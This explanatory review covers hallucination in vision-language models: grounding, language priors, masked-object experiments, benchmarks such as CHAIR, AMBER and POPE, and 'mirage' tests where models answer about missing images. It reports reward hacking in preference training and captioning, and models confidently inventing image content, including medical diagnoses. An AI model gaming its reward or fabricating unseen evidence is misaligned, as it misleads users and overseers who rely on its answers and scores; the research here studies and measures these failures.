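# Grounding and human-preference alignment as routes to more reliable vision-language models

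## How a vision-language model uses an image, and what "grounded" means

A vision-language model is a language model that takes an image along with text and answers in text. Papers also call it a multimodal large language model or a large vision-language model. People use these models to caption photographs, read charts and scanned pages, answer questions about a scene and operate software from screenshots. Their best-known fault is hallucination, which in this field means making a claim about the image that the image does not support. For example, a model may describe a kitchen correctly but add a kettle that is not there, in a sentence as fluent as the rest.

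Researchers try to make vision-language models more reliable in two main ways. Some work on grounding, which roughly means tying each answer to what the image shows. Others work on human-preference alignment, in which people, or a model standing in for them, compare two answers to the same question about an image and mark the better one. Developers then train the vision-language model to favour answers like the preferred one. Whether either approach needs the other depends a good deal on how the model processes an image.

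### From pixels to the next word

Yin, Fu and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey on Multimodal Large Language Models*, divide a typical model into an image encoder, a connector and a pretrained language model. Recent systems keep this design. A good example is the family of open models described in the Qwen team's *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025).

The image first goes to the encoder, a neural network that cuts it into small patches and turns each patch into a vector, a list of numbers that summarises the patch's content. Most encoders descend from CLIP, a pair of image and text networks trained together on captioned images so that each image's vector is similar to its own caption's vector and dissimilar to those of other images' captions. Qwen3-VL uses SigLIP-2, a later encoder of the same type.

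The connector then translates. It is a small network that maps image vectors into the space where the language model keeps its word vectors. In Qwen3-VL it has two layers and merges each two-by-two block of image vectors into a single "visual token". (This model also takes image features from three depths of the encoder and adds them to the first three layers of the language model, so that fine detail has a second way in.)

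After that the image has no special status. In the earlier Qwen2.5-VL, as *A failure of Imagination* (2026) describes it, the image vectors join the input sequence on the same footing as the vectors for words. The language model processes the whole sequence, image vectors and question together, and each position can draw on the positions before it. At the top, an output layer called the language modelling head takes the vector at the last position and gives every word in the vocabulary a score. The scores become probabilities, the system picks a word, appends it and runs again. What the model computes at each step is therefore

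p(next word | image, question, words so far).

This design does not force the language model to use the image. The language model can produce a probability for the next word whatever the image vectors contain, and it learned to do so from text before the encoder was attached. It is also by far the largest part. In Qwen-VL, an early member of the same family, Yin and colleagues count 7.7 billion parameters in the language model, 1.9 billion in the encoder and 0.08 billion in the connector. Among other designs, Flamingo adds layers inside the language model that attend to the image, and Fuyu-8b drops the encoder and projects raw patches directly.

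Training has three broad stages: pretraining, instruction tuning and preference training. Pretraining joins the encoder, the connector and the language model. The Qwen team first froze the encoder and the language model and trained only the connector, on about 67 billion tokens of captioned images, visual knowledge and text-recognition data. They then trained all three together on about a trillion tokens of mixed image and text data, another trillion with longer inputs, and a final 100 billion with very long ones. The *ZAYA1-VL-8B Technical Report* (2026) describes a curriculum much like this as the usual one. It also describes an alternative, native multimodal pretraining, in which developers introduce images while the language model is still learning language. This could integrate vision and language more tightly, but it requires far more image-text data and can destabilise early training.

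In instruction tuning, developers show the model an image, an instruction and a good answer, and train it to predict that answer word by word. Preference training comes last. It uses pairs of answers to the same image and question, with one answer marked as chosen and the other as rejected. Developers can use these pairs to train a reward model, a network that scores answers, and then use reinforcement learning to train the vision-language model to produce higher-scoring answers. They can also train the vision-language model on the pairs directly, as in direct preference optimisation (DPO). The amounts of data are tiny compared with pretraining. Yin and colleagues list preference sets of 5,700, 10,000 and 380,000 examples. Qwen3-VL's last phases are supervised tuning on worked reasoning, distillation from stronger models, and reinforcement learning.

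### Support, localisation and dependence

Engineers use "grounded" for three properties, and one can be present without another. An answer has support when every claim in it matches the image. A model has localisation when it can identify the region, usually a box, that a phrase refers to; the Qwen3-VL report uses the word in this sense when it lists "visual grounding" among its training tasks. An answer has dependence when changing the relevant part of the image would have changed the answer. *Analyzing and Mitigating Object Hallucination* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses this third sense when it changes one object in a picture to test whether a model can "ground its predictions in actual visual content".

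*When Words Speak Louder than Images* (Fang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses a beach scene in which some women are playing soccer and some men are playing volleyball. The model has to fill in the blank in "Some women are playing __ on the beach". The image shows that the answer is "soccer", but a model may answer "volleyball" because that is what people in sentences about beaches tend to play.

Other answers about the same picture could have support, localisation or dependence without having all three. Suppose one model writes that the men are playing volleyball. The image supports this claim, but if the model would have written the same words had the men been kicking a ball, the answer does not depend on the image. A second model draws an accurate box around the women but labels it "women playing volleyball", so the localisation is good but the image does not support the label. A third model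 also reports that the women are playing volleyball, but only because there is a net in the picture, and it would switch to soccer if someone erased the men and their net. That answer depends on the image, but on the wrong part of it, and it is false.

For reliability, it is useful to call an answer grounded only if the image supports every claim in it and the answer would change if the relevant part of the image changed. Models will answer many questions even with no image attached. An answer that doesn't depend on the image can still match it when the scene is typical, but it is likely to be wrong when the scene is unusual. Localisation, which means marking the part of the image an answer refers to, is a separate skill. It makes an answer easier to check, but a correct box is only weak evidence that the accompanying sentence is grounded.

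Philosophers used the word "grounding" first, for a different problem. In *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, Harnad (1990) asked how symbols that a computer manipulates only by their shape could mean anything to the computer itself, rather than just to the people reading its output. He compared this to learning Chinese as a first language from a Chinese-to-Chinese dictionary, where every definition leads only to more unknown characters. He proposed connecting the elementary symbols to sensory representations of the things they name. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière raise the same worry about networks that compute with vectors, but answer it differently. They argue that an internal state refers to something in the world if it carries information about that thing, perhaps through a long chain of human testimony, and if training selected the state because it carries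 that information. Image input is neither necessary nor sufficient for this. In the first version of the paper (2023), they conclude that CLIP does not qualify, because matching pictures to captions does not give it the function of being right about the world, but that training on human feedback with a standard of truthfulness can give a model such a function. Harnad replied in *Vector Grounding?* (2023) that at least a core set of words needs a direct connection to the things they name, through the capacity to recognise and handle those things. In *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*, Cojocariu (2026) agrees that reference is the right notion to ask about, but argues that the problem remains unsolved.

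This philosophical debate is about whether a model's states are about anything. The engineering senses of "grounded" concern whether a particular answer is right, and whether it is right because of the picture. A model could be grounded in the philosophical sense and still hallucinate often, because on Coelho Mollo and Millière's view a state has to be about kettles before it can be wrong about one. Settling the philosophical question either way would therefore not change how often a model describes objects that aren't in the image.

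### Why models underuse the image

Part of the explanation is the language prior, meaning what the model expects from the text alone, before it takes the image into account. Fang and colleagues put a number on it. They run the model without the picture, note the word it prefers, and compute

prior score = P(preferred word) / [P(preferred word) + P(correct word)].

If the text alone gives "volleyball" a probability of 0.6 and "soccer" 0.1, the score is 0.6/(0.6 + 0.1), or about 0.86. Across 2,839 sentences, each of the five models produced fewer correct completions when the score was higher.

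They also found that a model can get the word wrong and still answer some questions about the picture correctly. They collected cases in which a model guessed the wrong word from the text and kept it after receiving the image. In these cases, Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google, correctly answered 93% of questions like "Is soccer being played in the image?" and 88% of questions like "Are the women playing soccer?", but only 16% of questions like "Are the women playing volleyball?", where the right answer is no. The model seems to detect the soccer but fail to rule out volleyball. A general tendency to say yes would produce the same pattern, but it should lower accuracy on the "no" questions just as much when the image did correct the first guess, and in those cases the model got 60% of them right.

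*Believing Is Seeing* (2026) traces models' priors to ordinary word statistics. Word counts from two public collections of web text, used as stand-ins for the models' actual training data, predicted the priors of all five models in the study. The counts affected whether a model overrode the image mostly by changing the prior. When the researchers put the expected answer into the prompt, much as a leading question would, the log-odds that the image would prevail fell by 1.8 to 2.0 in each of three models, beyond the effect of the change in the prior. That cuts the odds by a factor of six or seven.

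Removing the priors altogether would be a mistake. *Seeing is Believing* (2026) cites work finding that they help with high-level reasoning and mislead mostly on tasks that depend on perception.

In a related error, an object in the image leads the model to mention absent objects that often occur with it. *Analyzing and Mitigating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (2023) named co-occurrence as one of three main factors in invented objects, along with the model's uncertainty and the object's position in the text. Li and colleagues show the effect at the output layer. They recorded the average score that the model gave to various absent objects while it captioned a picture containing a remote control, a bed and a person. "TV" and "laptop" scored well above objects that rarely appear near remote controls. The model had used the picture, in a sense, because recognizing the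 remote raised the score for "TV". Telling the model to pay more attention to the image is therefore too simple a fix, and Fang and colleagues likewise argue that attention alone will not stop a model from falling back on its prior.

Then there is the training objective. In instruction tuning, as in caption pretraining, the loss for an answer with words w₁, w₂, … is

loss = −Σ log p(wᵢ | image, question, w₁ … wᵢ₋₁).

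The training loss at each word depends only on the probability the model gives the reference word, and it rises as that probability falls. Suppose, with invented numbers, that nine in ten captions of the form "people playing __ on the beach" use "volleyball" and one in ten uses "soccer". A model that ignores the picture and assigns these words probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 has an average loss of −0.9 ln 0.9 − 0.1 ln 0.1, or about 0.33, on that word. A model that reads every picture perfectly has a loss of zero, so using the image lowers the average loss there by at most 0.33. The caption has dozens of other words, most of which the model can already predict from grammar and context. The gain from using the image shrinks as one word becomes more common, and at 99 to 1 it is about 0.06.

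The loss also doesn't depend on how the model divides the remaining probability among wrong words. If the reference word is "soccer" and the model gives it 0.7, the penalty is the same whether the other 0.3 goes to a plausible word like "volleyball" or an implausible one like "xylophone". Small incentives add up over a trillion tokens, and models clearly do learn to use images. But they learn it least well where the wrong word is most believable, which is also where a user is least likely to catch the mistake.

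### Objects masked out of training images

Li and colleagues directly tested whether a model's answers depend on the image. They took 500 pictures from the training portion of MSCOCO, a photograph collection that developers widely use to train vision-language models, so the pictures ought to be easy. In each picture they chose one object and made a copy with that object covered by a black patch. They then asked whether the object was present in each version, for example "Is there a laptop in the image?" The resulting benchmark, POPEv2, has 1,000 questions, and the correct answer is yes for half of them and no for the rest.

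| Model | Correct "yes", object visible (%) | Correct "no", object masked (%) |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 95.4 | 49.0 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 94.4 | 51.0 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 92.8 | 66.2 |
| InternVL2-26B | 87.0 | 65.2 |
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 88.4 | 94.2 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 96.2 | 77.8 |
| Qwen2-VL-72B | 94.6 | 64.2 |

LLaVA-1.5, a standard research model, still answered yes about half the time when the object was no longer visible, and most of the other models did so about a third of the time. Larger size did not help, and within the Qwen2-VL family the model with 2 billion parameters did far better than the one with 72 billion. A general tendency to answer "no" explains only a little of that difference, since the smaller model still found 88% of the visible objects.

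Li and colleagues then looked for where the model loses the information. They trained linear probes, simple classifiers that predict a single fact from a network's internal vectors, to detect whether a given object was present. The probes were trained on ordinary images and tested on masked ones. They were right about 95% of the time or more at every depth of the network, while the model's own yes-or-no answers were right 81% of the time. The researchers conclude that the vectors hold the correct information and that the output layer fails to turn it into words.

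The gap alone does not show that the output layer is at fault, because a probe is trained to answer one question, while the output layer has to work for every sentence the model might write. Their follow-up is stronger evidence. They had LLaVA-1.5-7B caption its own training images, collected the phrases that contained invented objects, and retrained only the output layer to make those phrases less likely, while continuing ordinary training on correct text. Accuracy on masked objects rose from 49% to 84%. The published figures also imply that accuracy on visible objects fell from 95% to roughly 82%, so some of the gain came from the model answering "no" more readily. Accuracy over both halves combined still rose by about eleven points.

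The experiment has limits. A black patch is unusual in a photograph, and a person who saw a laptop-shaped hole on a desk might also guess that it was a laptop. Every image comes from a training collection, so the scores in the table could reflect memory of a particular picture or a general expectation about desks. The models also date from 2024 or earlier. The experiment still shows that a model can score above 90% on visible objects while giving answers that hardly depend on whether the object is there.

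### The argument for needing both remedies

These findings suggest an argument that many people in the field accept in some form, though they seldom lay it out in steps.

1. A reliable answer makes claims that the image supports, and makes them because of what the image shows.
2. Supervised tuning raises the probability of good reference answers. It never marks a specific bad answer as worse, so a plausible wrong word can keep a good share of the probability.
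3. A comparison between two answers does mark the bad one. Training on comparisons supplies the signal that supervised tuning lacks.
4. A comparison records which answer won and leaves out why. If judges lean towards long, confident or well-phrased answers, a model can learn to win on style while using the image no better than before.
5. Comparisons therefore have to be tied to the image, by means of pairs that differ in a claim about it and judges who check that claim.
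6. So reliability needs both remedies: preference training to push plausible errors down, and grounding to make sure that the training rewards the right thing.

Premise 2 follows from the loss function, and some early results support the step from there to premise 3. *RLHF-V* (2023) paired a model's answers with versions in which people had corrected the hallucinated segments. Training on these pairs took less than an hour on eight processors and reduced hallucination without making the answers less helpful. But the retraining experiment by Li and colleagues made specific wrong phrases less likely without using preference pairs. Premise 3 therefore holds in a weaker form than people usually give it. Some signal against particular errors does seem to help, and comparisons are one way to provide it.

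Preference training itself provides evidence for premise 4. Jing, Chen and colleagues (2025) report in *A Comprehensive Analysis for Visual Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* that an earlier team ran into reward hacking, where a model raises its score without improving at what the score is meant to measure. That team responded by giving the reward model image captions and correct answers to check against, which is premise 5 in practice. Li and colleagues also ran the masked-object test on two preference-trained versions of LLaVA-1.5-7B. One of them, HA-DPO, cut the share of captions containing an invented object from 46.7% to 39.9%, but its score on masked objects rose only from 49.0% to 53.6%. The other, POVID, reached 62.8% on masked objects while its captions got slightly worse. Evidently, a method can do much to reduce invented objects and little to make the model depend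 more on the image, or vice versa.

The rival view is that special training against particular errors treats a symptom, and that models with better encoders, more data or greater general capability would make fewer mistakes about images and not need such training. Many researchers assume something like this. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026) observes that most existing remedies treat visual failures as a lack of visual capability and rely on new encoders, new training recipes, or cropping and zooming.

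Jing and colleagues offer the most direct evidence that errors arise before the language model processes the visual input. When they replaced the image with a written list of the objects in it, LLaVA's language model scored between 99% and 100% on yes-or-no questions about those objects. CLIP on its own scored 83% to 87% when choosing between a true and a false description of the same pictures. Jing and colleagues also found that the connector preserved the visual information but placed it almost at right angles to the matching captions, with cosine similarities of 0.03 to 0.06, where 1 would be a perfect match.

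The written-list test, though, shows only that the language model can read a list. It doesn't show whether the model makes full use of image vectors. CLIP's score doesn't settle how much information those vectors hold either, because on randomly chosen absent objects the larger LLaVA model got 91% right, against 83% for the encoder it relies on. *NoLan* (2026) tested the encoder alone on cases in which LLaVA-1.5 had hallucinated an object, and found that the encoder could still tell with high accuracy whether the object was there. This agrees with the probes of Li and colleagues and suggests that these errors arise in the language model.

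The masked-object scores partly support both views. LLaVA-NeXT-7B, which takes in images at higher resolution, did much better than LLaVA-1.5-7B, and Li and colleagues conclude that better perception matters more than a bigger language model. Qwen2-VL-2B scored 94% on masked objects before any retraining, which fits the rival view. But a far larger and generally more capable model in the same family scored 64%, so greater capability does not by itself make a model rely on the image. It is still an open question whether better encoders and data could reliably do so without training against particular errors.

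## Measuring whether a model uses its image

Before a team trains a model to rely more on its images, it needs to know how much the model already relies on them. Accuracy on ordinary questions is a poor guide to this. In *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on questions with the right images attached. Its accuracy rose from 49% to 56%. But given a blank or unrelated image, the model answered as if the image supported the question 96% of the time, up from 45% before fine-tuning.

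A baseline measurement that catches such a change goes roughly like this:

1. Choose several hundred images that the model has not trained on, with a list of what each one contains.
2. Fix the prompt, the length limit and the method of picking words, since all three affect the scores.
3. Have the model describe each image. Count the objects it invents and the share of the real objects it mentions.
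4. Ask yes-or-no questions about objects that are in the image and objects that are not. Record how often the model says yes as well as how often it is right.
5. Ask questions that need the image, first with the image, then with none, then with a blank one and a wrong one. Record how often the model answers anyway, and how often it declines when the right image is there.
6. Have people check a sample of the automatic scores, keep every output, and repeat the same steps after training.

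Steps 3 and 4 test support, while step 5 tests dependence. Localisation is scored separately, by how much the model's box overlaps one drawn by a person.

### Counting objects in a description

The oldest of these scores is CHAIR, short for Caption Hallucination Assessment with Image Relevance. Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues (2018), in *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning*, designed it for the MSCOCO photographs and limited it to 80 types of object. A program splits the caption into words, makes plurals singular and uses a list of synonyms to match words to types, so that "player" becomes "person". It then compares the result with the objects in the picture, which it takes both from the outlines that annotators drew and from captions that people wrote. There are two versions:

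per-object CHAIR = invented objects / all objects mentioned

per-caption CHAIR = captions with at least one invented object / all captions

Suppose a photograph of a kitchen contains eight of the 80 types: a person, a sink, an oven, a refrigerator, a cup, a bowl, a chair and a clock. The model writes, "A woman stands at the sink beside an oven, with a cup and a microwave on the counter." The program finds five objects (person, sink, oven, cup, microwave) and skips "counter", which is not on its list. The photograph has no microwave, so per-object CHAIR is 1/5, or 20%. The per-caption score counts this as one bad caption and would do the same if all five objects were invented, a limitation that *THRONE* (2024) points out. The model mentioned four of the eight real objects, so its coverage is 4/8, or 50%.

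CHAIR doesn't measure coverage. If the model had written only "A woman stands at the sink", both CHAIR scores would be zero and coverage would be 25%. A model can therefore improve its CHAIR score by describing less, so a fair comparison has to hold coverage equal. CHAIR also doesn't detect wrong colours, counts or positions, or invented objects outside the 80 types, such as a kettle.

AMBER adds coverage. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *AMBER*, collected 1,004 images, avoiding the collections that developers commonly train on. Annotators listed every visible object, including background ones such as the floor, and also listed objects that were absent but that a model might well imagine. The prompt is "Describe this image." AMBER reports both kinds of CHAIR score (it calls the per-caption one Hal), along with

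coverage = real objects mentioned / all real objects annotated

and Cog, the share of mentioned objects that are on the list of likely imaginings. If the annotators had put "microwave" on that list, the kitchen caption would have a Cog of 1/5.

The results show why one metric is not enough. GPT-4V, the strongest model in the study, had the lowest per-object hallucination rate, at 4.6%, and the highest coverage, at 67%. Yet 31% of its descriptions contained an invented object, compared with 24% for Qwen-VL, which covered only 49% of the objects. A description that mentions more objects has more chances to include an invented one. If each mention had an independent 5% chance of being false, 23% of five-object descriptions and 40% of ten-object descriptions would contain an error.

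Reported results often omit coverage. AMBER's overall score averages only the per-object hallucination result and the result on yes-or-no questions, and *PruneHal* (2025) reports AMBER's three hallucination scores without coverage. AMBER also misses some unusual hallucinated objects, because its program first discards every noun that appears nowhere in the annotations.

Scores from different papers are hard to compare. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs via Object-aware Preference Optimization* (2025) notes that AMBER scores each caption and then averages the scores, while CHAIR pools the objects from all captions. If we add a second caption to the kitchen example, and it mentions two objects that are both real, averaging gives (20% + 0%)/2 = 10%, while pooling gives 1/7, or about 14%.

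Caption length matters more. The captioners that Rohrbach and colleagues tested in 2018 wrote single sentences, and 7% to 18% of their captions contained an invented object. Testers now usually ask for detail. *Not Blind but Silenced* (2026) uses the prompt "Please help me describe the image in detail" and allows 512 tokens, and *Learning to Instruct for Visual Instruction Tuning* (2025) sets the same limit on 500 random MSCOCO images. The longer captions probably explain much of why LLaVA-1.5-7B, a far more capable model, did much worse, at 46.7%, when Li and colleagues tested it. How the model picks words matters too. The rate for one of the 2018 captioners rose from 10.8% to 12.2% when the system kept five candidate sentences as it wrote instead of one.

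Rohrbach and colleagues also found an early case of reward hacking. CIDEr is a standard measure of how closely a caption resembles human-written ones. Using reinforcement learning to improve one captioner's CIDEr score raised it from 107.6 to 117.2, but the share of captions with an invented object also rose, from 8.4% to 13.6%.

HalFscore combines invention and omission in a single number, and it includes attributes and relations. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *PerturboLLaVA*, use GPT-4o to break the model's caption and a detailed human description into triplets such as (clock, on, wall) or (mirror, is, pink). GPT-4o then matches the two sets. Precision is the share of the model's concepts that match, recall is the share of the human description's concepts that the model mentioned, and

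HalFscore = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

If we count only objects, the kitchen caption has a precision of 0.8 and a recall of 0.5, for an F1 score of 0.62. A caption that mentioned three real objects and no invented ones would score only 0.55, yet someone who cannot see the picture might well prefer it. Rohrbach and colleagues cite a study in which visually impaired people differed over whether they wanted coverage or correctness, so it is safer to report precision and recall separately.

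MMHal-Bench, which Sun and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses questions that are more open-ended. GPT-4 judges each answer and gives it one overall score. Chen and colleagues object that such a score lacks detail, and that earlier measures in general tend to favour short, confident answers. Models used as judges also have biases. The benchmark has only 96 questions, so a hallucination rate near 50% has a margin of error of about ten percentage points.

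### Yes-or-no questions

*Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* by Li, Du and colleagues (2023) introduced POPE, which tests a model with yes-or-no questions instead of checking the descriptions it writes. The tester asks questions such as "Is there a clock in the image?", half about objects that are there and half about objects that are not. The absent objects are random ones, common ones, or ones that often appear alongside something in the picture. Besides accuracy, testers report the yes ratio, the share of all questions to which the model answers yes, which would be 50% for a perfect model.

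Take 100 questions, with 50 objects present and 50 absent, and three imaginary models:

| Model | "Yes" when present | "Yes" when absent | Accuracy | Yes ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 45 of 50 | 25 of 50 | 70% | 70% |
| B | 35 of 50 | 15 of 50 | 70% | 50% |
| C | 25 of 50 | 5 of 50 | 70% | 30% |

Model A answers yes too often, Model C answers no too often, and Model B makes both errors equally often. Accuracy alone would not show these differences. Training that only makes a model answer yes less often could make A behave like C without improving its ability to recognize what is in the image.

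Early models behaved a lot like A. When Wang and colleagues asked about absent objects that a model might imagine, the first LLaVA correctly said no only 4% of the time, and GPT-4V did so 90%. POPE also tests only whether objects are present. AMBER adds yes-or-no questions about colour, number, action and whether two objects touch. Most of the nine models scored roughly 60% to 75% on the questions about touching.

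### Taking the image away

A model that guessed correctly without looking at the image would get a perfect score on every measure so far. Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues tested for this in *Mirage*, a Stanford study from March 2026, by asking models about images without sending any.

The Phantom-0 test set has 200 open-ended questions, ten in each of 20 categories, ranging from chest X-rays and pathology slides to birds, circuit diagrams and paintings. A typical question is "What type of fracture is visible in this chest X-ray?" The prompt does not mention that the image is missing. GPT-5 then classifies each response by whether it mentions the missing image or expresses any uncertainty. The mirage rate is the share of responses that do neither.

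The models, which included GPT-5, Gemini-3-Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, confidently described absent images more than 60% of the time on average. Gemini-3-Pro gave the number of a non-existent Texas licence plate as "BYR 3342". It identified the language of a non-existent newspaper as Spanish at one setting and Chinese at another. Adding a common instruction to rely on the visual evidence raised the rate to between 90% and 100% for most models. The same models flagged the missing image more often in the companies' own chat interfaces, but not when the prompt stated the number of attachments.

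The researchers asked Gemini-3-Pro 200 times for a diagnosis from each of five kinds of medical image, using a prompt that listed an attachment when there was none. "Normal" was among the most common answers, but the model named diseases more often in total, including heart attacks and melanoma. A patient whose image failed to upload might not be able to tell that the diagnosis was made up.

The reliability of the 60% figure depends on the judge, which checks only whether a response admits the image is missing or expresses doubt. A one-word answer such as "Mars" therefore counts as a mirage even though it describes nothing. Ahmed and colleagues ran the same judging prompt with a smaller model and had people label 420 responses. The judge flagged 96% of the responses that people labeled mirages, but people disagreed with about half of its flags. Their set included wrong images, and a judge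 that reads only the response cannot tell when a model has correctly described the wrong image. Phantom-0 has no images, so the judge probably overcounts mirages less there.

### How much of a benchmark score needs the image

Asadi and colleagues then ran four models (Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.1, and versions 2.5 and 3 of Gemini Pro) on six standard benchmarks, with and without the images, and computed

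mirage score = accuracy without images / accuracy with images.

On average, the models kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy. Averages for individual benchmarks ranged from 60% to 99%, with the medical benchmarks at the high end.

These figures include lucky guesses. Suppose a model answers 60% of four-option questions correctly with images and 45% without. Its mirage score is 45/60, or 75%. But random guessing gets 25%, so a model that knew nothing without the image would still have a mirage score of 25/60, or 42%. Subtracting chance from both accuracies gives (45 − 25)/(60 − 25) = 20/35, or 57%. The correction assumes a model guesses evenly among the options when it does not know the answer, which is only roughly true.

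It makes a large difference to the study's results. For three of the models, Asadi and colleagues published how many questions each got right without images. The last column below corrects for chance, assuming four answer options per question for MMMU-Pro, a set of university-level questions, and five for the two medical and biological sets.

| Benchmark and model | With images (%) | Without (%) | Mirage score (%) | Corrected for chance (%) |
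|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro, GPT-5.1 | 76.0 | 47.9 | 63 | 45 |
| MMMU-Pro, Gemini-2.5-Pro | 68.0 | 49.6 | 73 | 57 |
| MMMU-Pro, Gemini-3-Pro | 81.0 | 44.6 | 55 | 35 |
| MedXpertQA-MM, GPT-5.1 | 65.5 | 43.9 | 67 | 52 |
| MedXpertQA-MM, Gemini-2.5-Pro | 65.9 | 49.2 | 75 | 64 |
| MedXpertQA-MM, Gemini-3-Pro | 77.8 | 37.9 | 49 | 31 |
| MicroVQA, GPT-5.1 | 61.5 | 43.8 | 71 | 57 |
| MicroVQA, Gemini-2.5-Pro | 63.5 | 44.9 | 71 | 57 |
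| MicroVQA, Gemini-3-Pro | 68.8 | 32.1 | 47 | 25 |

The paper states that for every model and benchmark pair, accuracy without images was larger than the gain from adding them. That is not true of these counts for Gemini-3-Pro on MedXpertQA-MM and MicroVQA, perhaps because the counts come from a separate run. Still, after the correction, between a quarter and nearly two thirds of the above-chance accuracy remains without images.

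A high mirage score may reflect the benchmark more than the model. If the wording gives the answer away, a model that uses images perfectly will also get it right without one. Ahmed and colleagues express this as the information that the image carries about the answer once the question is known:

I(answer; image | question) = H(answer | question) − H(answer | question, image),

where H measures uncertainty. For the invented beach captions discussed earlier, it is the 0.33 that a model could gain by reading the picture. Where it is zero, accuracy cannot separate a model that looks from one that does not.

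A high score on ReXVQA, a benchmark of questions about chest X-rays, is no evidence that a model can read X-rays. Asadi and colleagues trained a text-only language model with 3 billion parameters on 100,000 of the benchmark's questions and answers, with the X-rays removed. On held-out questions, it beat every frontier model they compared it with, and it beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. It is unlikely to have seen the answers beforehand, because the base model is about nine months older than the benchmark. However, it had trained on 100,000 questions written in the same way, and the radiologists presumably had not. Its results show very little about skill at reading X-rays.

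Benchmark designers have long tried to weed out such questions by telling a model that the image is missing and asking it to guess, but this may not catch enough of them. In tests by Asadi and colleagues, GPT-5.1 was less accurate on all three benchmarks when given this instruction than when asked the same questions with no mention of the missing image. On MMMU-Pro, it did worse in 23 of 30 subjects and better in five. Asadi and colleagues suggest that a model that answers as if an image exists uses hidden patterns that it does not use when told to guess. However, the instruction also asked for a written reason, and this change in the prompt could explain some of the drop.

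Their remedy, B-Clean, uses the silent version of the test. Each model answers the whole benchmark without images. The testers discard every question that at least one model got right, then compare the models, with images, on the rest. This left 23% to 26% of the questions on three benchmarks. On MMMU-Pro, GPT-5.1's score fell from 76.0% to 67.1%, below Gemini-2.5-Pro's, which stayed at 68%. The models' ranking also changed on MedXpertQA-MM.

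B-Clean discards many good questions along with the bad. If three models guessed independently on a five-option question that really needed the image, at least one would be right 49% of the time, and the question would be removed. Every model's text-based answer to the remaining questions was wrong, so a model that relies even partly on the text will do especially badly on them. That may be why GPT-5.1 scored only 15.4% on the cleaned MicroVQA, which is below chance. Asadi and colleagues say that the cleaned scores are useful only for comparing the models that took part in the cleaning.

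### Blank images and wrong images

A missing image is the easiest case to notice. Ahmed and colleagues took 1,000 questions from ten fields and asked each one four times: with the right image, a black image, a real image from the same field, and a real image from a different field. The judge is given a caption of whatever image the model received, so it does not penalise a model for accurately describing the wrong picture. People still rejected about 40% of the mirages the judge reported.

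When given a blank or wrong image, ten open models with no special training answered as though the image fitted the question in 45% to 88% of cases. Qwen2.5-VL-7B had the lowest rate. It made this error with 74% of black images, 38% of wrong images from the same field and 24% of wrong images from another field. Larger versions made fewer errors overall, with rates of 39% at 32 billion parameters and 28% at 72 billion. After training on examples where the right response was to decline, the 7-billion-parameter model almost never made the error with black images but still made it with 24% of wrong images from the same field. A test that used only missing or black images would not have detected these remaining errors.

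A model that always declined to answer would pass all of these tests, so testers also need to count refusals when the model has the right image. Two training runs of another model, InternVL3-8B, differed only in their random seed. The first had a mirage rate of 14% and wrongly declined 6% of valid questions. The second had a lower mirage rate, 3%, but wrongly declined 44% of valid questions.

### OpenAI's missing-image test

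OpenAI reported a much lower figure for one of the models in the Stanford study. In a test described in *Introducing GPT-5* (2025), it removed the images from CharXiv, a set of questions about charts in scientific papers. OpenAI's earlier model o3 still gave confident answers 86.7% of the time, compared with 9% for GPT-5.

One reason for the gap is that OpenAI had trained GPT-5 for this situation. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes training tasks in which developers removed something essential, such as the image, and rewarded the model for admitting that it could not do the task. CharXiv without its images closely resembles those tasks, while Phantom-0 covers a wider range of subjects, including X-rays, handwriting and birds. The scoring also differs, since OpenAI counted responses that a classifier labelled deceptive, while the Stanford judge counted every response that showed no doubt.

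The required form of the answer can matter even more. OpenAI repeated the test on GPT-5.2 in December 2025. Its *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports a rate of 88.8% when prompts set strict rules such as "Only output an integer", and 54% when the rules were lenient. A model that follows an integer-only rule can't mention that the chart is missing. Ahmed and colleagues found the same with Qwen2.5-VL-7B, whose rate rose from 45% to 90% when the prompt asked for a direct answer. But GPT-5.1's rate was 34% under both strict and lenient rules. Both GPT-5 results can therefore be right, but neither rate would hold for other questions and prompts.

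### Two failures under one name

It is impossible to tell from a model's answer alone whether it used the image it was given. In *Mirage Probes*, Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) examined the internals of two open models, Ovis2.5-2B and Qwen3-32B-VL-Instruct. To get examples of each behaviour, they first ran every question with and without its image. They labelled the response with the image "mirage-like" if both responses gave the same answer in similar words, and "non-mirage-like" if the model without the image asked for it or said that it could not answer. They excluded the other cases.

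They then trained linear probes to predict the label from the models' internal vectors. To keep the probes from just learning which topics cause trouble, they paired rewordings of the same question about the same image that had led to different labels. On radiology questions, probes on the models' main internal vectors were right 72% to 75% of the time, compared with 59% to 62% for a classifier that saw only the text and 50% for chance. The lead was often smaller on the other benchmarks. Probes that used the difference between the vectors with and without the image reached 96% to 97% on radiology, which is less surprising given that the label comes from comparing those two runs.

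From differences between the benchmarks, Ben-Levi and colleagues argue that mirages are two separate failures. In one, which they call textual bias, the question gives enough away that the model answers from the words alone. In the other, which they call a spurious image, the model forms an internal picture of something that is not there and answers from that. To tell them apart, they measure how much the question's text helps:

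PHI = log p(correct answer | question) − log p(correct answer | "What is the answer?").

For Ovis, the average was 1.20 on MMMU-Pro, so the question text typically multiplied the probability of the right answer by about 3.3. On the radiology questions, the average was −0.41, so the text made the right answer less likely, but mirage-like answers were common there too. Something other than helpful wording must have produced them, and Ben-Levi and colleagues propose spurious images as the cause.

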